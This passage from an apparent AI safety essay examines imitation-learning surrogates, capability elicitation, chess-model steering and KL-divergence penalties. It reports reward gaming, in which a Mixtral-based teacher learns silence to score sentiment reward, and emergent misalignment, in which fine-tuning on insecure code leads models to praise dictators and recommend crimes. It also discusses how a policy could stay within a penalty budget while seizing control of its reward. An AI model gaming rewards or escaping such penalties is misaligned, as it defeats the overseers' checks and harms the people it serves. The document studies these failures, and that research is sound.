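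The imitator did much better than its bounds in a toy example. It took over from a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and it had about half a million models on its list. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it requested help about 487 times per run, or on 1.5% of steps, and no client ever quit. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's bound on the sum would be more than 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed the number of steps.

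The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Cohen and colleagues show that the imitator is computable if its list contains only programs with a suitable time limit. But it has to compare every program on the list with the demonstrator's record. There are about two trillion possible programs of up to 40 bits, and a program that describes a person would be far longer than that.

Practical systems replace the list with a handful of trained networks and request help when the networks disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this made imitators more robust. But the handful may not include the true model, and networks fine-tuned from the same base model may share its mistakes. If all of them have learned to brake in response to the light on the dashboard, none will brake as the car approaches the pedestrian, and the system won't request help because the networks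 agree.

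## Whether prompting, steering or further training brings out hidden optimization

An imitator that asks for help does less than it could. Users usually want more from a surrogate, and they try to get it by choosing a better prompt, changing the network's activations or training it further. If the surrogate then becomes much better at reaching some outcome, it may have contained a planner all along. The improvement could also come from using the surrogate's predictions differently, or from a planner that the further training built. If training built the planner, the risk lies only in the new model and not in the original surrogate.

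### Selecting, combining and creating abilities

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish elicitation from creation by what a model can practically produce in a limited number of attempts before the training. Training is elicitation if it makes such behaviour more frequent, and creation if it enables the model to practically produce other behaviour within that limit. The distinction depends on the number of attempts allowed, because a language model gives almost any text a probability above zero and so could produce it given enough attempts.

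Elicitation can still change a model dramatically, even when reinforcement learning includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. If q is the original model, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

Suppose the original model gives a careless answer with probability 0.9 and a careful one with probability 0.01, and the careful answer earns one more point. With β = 1, the odds of the careful answer relative to the careless one rise by a factor of 2.7, and the careful answer stays rare. With β = 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of 148, and the careful answer becomes more common than the careless one. The model could give the careful answer from the start, but a user who saw only typical answers would think it had learned something new.

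Training a model to combine abilities it already has falls somewhere between bringing out a hidden ability and creating a new one. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task once in 1,024 attempts on average, so a tester who allows 64 attempts has only a 6% chance of seeing a success. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the task 60% of the time. The tester would probably record this as a new ability, even though the model could already do every step.

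Experiments on language models have found that reinforcement learning can both elicit abilities a model already has and combine them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught some models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, others by working backwards, and others by using either method at random, then trained them with reinforcement learning on harder puzzles. Models that knew one method levelled off at about 50–60% accuracy. Those that knew both reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which method suited which puzzle. The researchers saw no new methods appear.

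*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, argues that models do gain new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that practice on solvable parts lets a model build chains of reasoning it lacked before. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat chaining as an improvement to an existing method, so part of the dispute is about what counts as new.

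Combination may matter more for mesa-optimization than it first appears, because later training could join a surrogate's separate abilities into an optimizer that the surrogate did not contain before. A search has to propose options, predict their results and compare them. A surrogate might learn to do each of these because doing so helps it predict people.

### Steering a chess model's estimate of skill

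A surrogate of many players has to estimate how good the current ones are, and changing that estimate can change how well it plays. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on the text of 16 million online games. The models were trained only to predict the next character, without being given the rules or the players' ratings. A probe on the larger model still classified White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a model with random weights.

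Karvonen then averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding this "skill vector" during play raised the larger model's score against Stockfish's weakest setting from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting it lowered the score to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%.

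Random moves look like those of very weak players, and the probe classified 99.4% of games with such moves as low-skill. A good predictor should continue these games badly, just as the bookkeeper surrogate should follow an incriminating ledger with a disguised payment. The vector seems to override the inference that the players are weak. It had less hidden skill to bring out in normal games, perhaps because the players in the data had an average rating of 1690, which was above the model's level.

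Steering therefore brought out stronger play that the model had already learned. Karvonen did not test for look-ahead, so the stronger play could come from better rules as easily as from planning.

### Outplaying everyone in the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on human games, leaving out all players above a certain rating. Models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, which seems to require a hidden planner.

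They did so only when the researchers lowered the sampling temperature almost to zero. Sampling at temperature T raises each move's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a low temperature favours the most likely moves.

Suppose a position has eight legal moves. Of every 100 players, 30 find the best move, and the others make unrelated mistakes, with ten choosing each of the remaining seven moves. A perfect surrogate gives the best move a probability of 0.3. At a temperature of 1 it plays that move 30% of the time, like the players themselves. At 0.5 it does so 0.09/(0.09 + 7 × 0.01), or 56%, of the time. At 0.25 it does so 92% of the time, and near zero it plays the best move every time. Lowering the temperature in effect takes a vote among the players, which cancels out their mistakes, so the surrogate finds the best move more often without looking any moves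 ahead.

Mistakes that people share don't cancel. If 60 of the 100 players take a pawn when doing so loses the game, the surrogate at low temperature will always take it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every player is equally likely to have supplied each move, a perfect surrogate at temperature 1 can't outperform the best player, because its average result is the average of theirs. The experiment also fits the voting explanation in other ways. Low temperature helped a lot in a few positions and only a little in most. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, and its training games were less varied. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does. They say their result shows that the model removed errors, and isn't evidence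 of new abstract reasoning.

Voting also works on facts. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on the writings of 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts in an invented world. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly because the experts' errors were scattered and their correct beliefs agreed. Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model could surpass the experts without voting. If one expert knows which town a painter came from and another knows which country the town is in, a model may be able to name the painter's country, though neither expert could.

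Outperforming its human targets is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate contains a hidden optimizer. But it does undermine one reason to expect surrogates to be safe, which is that they copy human limits. Sampling at low temperature removes random slips, including some that would spoil a person's harmful plan.

### What self-play could recover

Further training can change a network more than steering does. Miłosz and colleagues took a Leela network that had learned to imitate a search and trained it for 2,000 steps on games against itself, without search. Training reinforced moves that led to better positions than the network had predicted. In the main version, a penalty also discouraged the network from abandoning moves it had originally rated highly. Accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles, and from 77% to 81% on positions with a forced checkmate in four moves.

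If the training had released a strong planner that the network normally suppressed, the retrained network should have found some solutions that the original had almost ruled out. The original network chose wrongly in 6,840 puzzle positions. The table shows how many of these errors were corrected by each of two versions of the training.

| Probability the original gave the solution | Positions | Share corrected |
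|---|---:|---:|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0% |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

Miłosz and colleagues call this the promotion of near misses. Self-play can reinforce a move only after the network has played it. Their method also lowered the temperature when the network predicted the result with high confidence, which made unlikely moves even rarer. At a temperature of 0.5, a move with a probability of 4% is played about 0.17% of the time if the only alternative has a probability of 96%.

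The gains mostly came from ability that the networks were already close to showing. Sandmann and colleagues' steering, which solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, also worked on a network that had often found the answer already. Miłosz and colleagues suspect that self-play corrects the same bias towards safe moves, but they measured the network's choices and did not trace the correction through its layers.

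Solving puzzles better didn't make the network a much stronger player either. The version with the main penalty and the variable temperature gained only about 12 Elo points (±8). A network trained directly on puzzle solutions reached 96.8% accuracy but lost 258 points. Drawing out an ability on one kind of test can therefore make a surrogate worse at the wider task.

The 5% threshold is specific to this experiment, which was short and kept the network close to its starting point. Reinforcement learning can create new abilities, since programs that began with random weights have reached superhuman play through much longer self-play. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the obstacle for language models as problems on which every attempt fails, leaving nothing to reinforce. Training on easier problems first may overcome this obstacle.

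### Narrow training that changes the character

A small amount of training can change a language model's apparent goals. After Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that such answers made up 20% of replies to eight selected questions and 6% of replies to a set of 48. The effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training presented the same code as material for a security course.

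The goal-mixture formula may explain this. Someone who quietly hands over insecure code is more likely than average to be malicious in other ways, so training on that code shifts the model towards malicious authors in general. The incriminating ledger shifted the bookkeeper surrogate in the same way for a single session, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights, so the shift persists across sessions.

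Nadaf found supporting evidence in a model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful training, the model had a set of internal directions that distinguished reckless speakers from cautious ones. Blocking these directions during harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, though it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Adding the directions to the model before fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got up to 62% by amplifying a single feature in one of four open models. Web pages about villains and domination strongly activated the features responsible for misalignment. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same material did.

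Researchers still dispute why the training generalizes so widely. In Nadaf's fine-tuning on Betley's code, the insecure version produced no more misaligned answers than the educational one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument that a broad change is easier for training to find than a narrow one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rates shift substantially depending on which judge or threshold is used to score the same answers. The experiments are good evidence that narrow training can change which kind of agent a model acts as. However, they usually test short answers, which can reveal a malicious character but not whether the model searches for ways to achieve malicious ends.

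### Close to the surrogate but far from the person

In Cohen and colleagues' analysis, the penalty that developers hope will prevent such changes measures the wrong distance. It limits how far the policy diverges from the original surrogate, but developers want the policy to stay close to the trusted person the surrogate imitates. Let p be that person, q the surrogate, and π the policy that seeks reward. Imitation learning makes KL(p‖q) small and the penalty keeps KL(π‖q) small, but KL(π‖p) can be infinite even when both are tiny.

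Suppose a trusted bookkeeper never sends the firm's money to a private account, but her surrogate gives such a transfer a probability of 0.001. This error adds only about 0.001 nats to the surrogate's loss. A policy that always makes the transfer has a KL divergence from the surrogate of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, so a limit of ten nats allows it. The policy's divergence from the bookkeeper herself is infinite, so any finite limit on that divergence would rule it out.

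Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem persists even for their ideal Bayesian imitator. Let U be the policy's utility function, such as its total reward, and let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Suppose an event E has just happened for the first time. For any score v below the best achievable, there is a policy that expects to score more than v and satisfies

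KL(π‖q) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(v · q(history)) + d.

The divergence is in bits and covers the policy's whole remaining lifetime. The expected score uses the surrogate's own predictions of the world, q(history) is the probability the surrogate assigned to everything so far, and d is a constant.

The proof uses the same rival hypotheses as before, which differ from the originals only once E has occurred. Each rival then searches for a policy that scores above v and follows it. The right-hand side is the total number of extra program bits this takes, Δ. Since every hypothesis has such a rival, a share of at least 2^(−Δ) of the surrogate's prediction follows the high-scoring policy after E, and the penalty for adopting that policy is at most Δ bits.

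The total penalty doesn't grow with how long the policy runs, so the average penalty per action can become arbitrarily small. If a near-perfect score requires seizing control of the reward, a penalty that looks strict at each step may not prevent it.

Cohen and colleagues' experiment with Mixtral shows how a policy can use a divergence budget. Mixtral played a student, and a second policy that started from Mixtral's predictions played a teacher. The teacher received a reward for positive sentiment in each student reply, and its total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

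The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to do the same. The program that scored sentiment rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half a point. Empty replies are short, so many of them could fit in a conversation of fixed length. The teacher used much of its budget to establish the silence, after which Mixtral predicted more silence and continuing used very little of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's teaching over the 20-nat version's in 88.7% of cases.

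A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the surrogate would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would not reply to remarks like the student's. If they are right, the policy was further from human teachers than from the surrogate. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, although the average penalty per word was lower.

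One in 22,000 is far below the 5% at which self-play stopped correcting the chess network. The difference may be that silence builds up in steps and training can reward each one, whereas a chess puzzle often depends on one move. Five steps with a probability of 13.5% each have a joint probability of about one in 22,000.

In this experiment, the search for reward came from the reinforcement learning, which resembles the learning loops that Byrnes expects developers to add. Mixtral had only failed to rule out silence, and it needed no hidden goal to do that. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested, since the theorem concerns policies that are simple because they maximise reward, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward.

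In reply to an online summary by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one reader argued that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too, so imitation need not be the weaker constraint. Another answered that rewards extend further, because people would gladly reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps that no person would have taken. This is a good reason to want some freedom from imitation, but it also means a safe penalty would lose some of the benefits of reinforcement learning.

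One reader compared the silent teacher to images altered slightly to fool a classifier, and suggested applying the penalty to summaries of a conversation as well as to its individual words. The summary "the teacher never spoke" would look odd. But a surrogate would have to estimate how odd, and it might be just as unlikely to rule out simple summaries it had never seen.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to measure a policy's divergence from the cautious imitator that asks for help. As long as the trusted person is among the hypotheses to which the imitator gives serious weight, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. The policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. If the bookkeeper would never make the private transfer, a policy held to any finite limit won't make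 it either.

Because this imitator has no practical version, developers might use a group of trained networks instead. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where failure could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant hypotheses.
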